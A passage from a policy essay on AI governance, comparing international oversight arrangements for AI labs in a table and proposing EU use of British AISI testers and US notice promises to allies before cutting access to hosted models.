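| Board like the FSB | National regulators with legal power | The same regulators | Governments, or labs through fees | Governments, by promise | The home regulator acts, if it can |
| Agency like the IAEA | Governments | International inspectors | Member states | States that ratify | The agency reports its government |
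| UK-Canada testing | The lab | AISI, if the lab admits it | Taxpayers | The two governments, by promise | Testers wait for the launch |
| Manchester Compact | Each government, under its own laws | Independent checkers, not yet named | Not settled | Governments, by promise | Depends on national law |

Governments could fill some of the gaps by combining what they already have. The EU has legal powers over models on its market but is short of testers, while Britain has testers but lacks such powers. In principle, the Commission could appoint people from AISI as its independent experts. A lab that refused them would risk a fine, which it would not under any arrangement in the table. This would work only for models on sale in Europe, and Britain might hesitate to take part if the White House objected.

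Canada's access depends on a different kind of promise, because even a perfect test result wouldn't oblige anyone to open its account. The United States could agree with its allies not to cut off their hospitals, banks and power companies from a hosted model without, say, two weeks' notice, except during an attack. Labs could promise in their contracts to keep an older version running in the meantime, as Anthropic did in June. Washington would keep its veto, so it would give up much less than it would under a treaty. The allies would still depend on American models, but they'd have time to move their most important work to something else.
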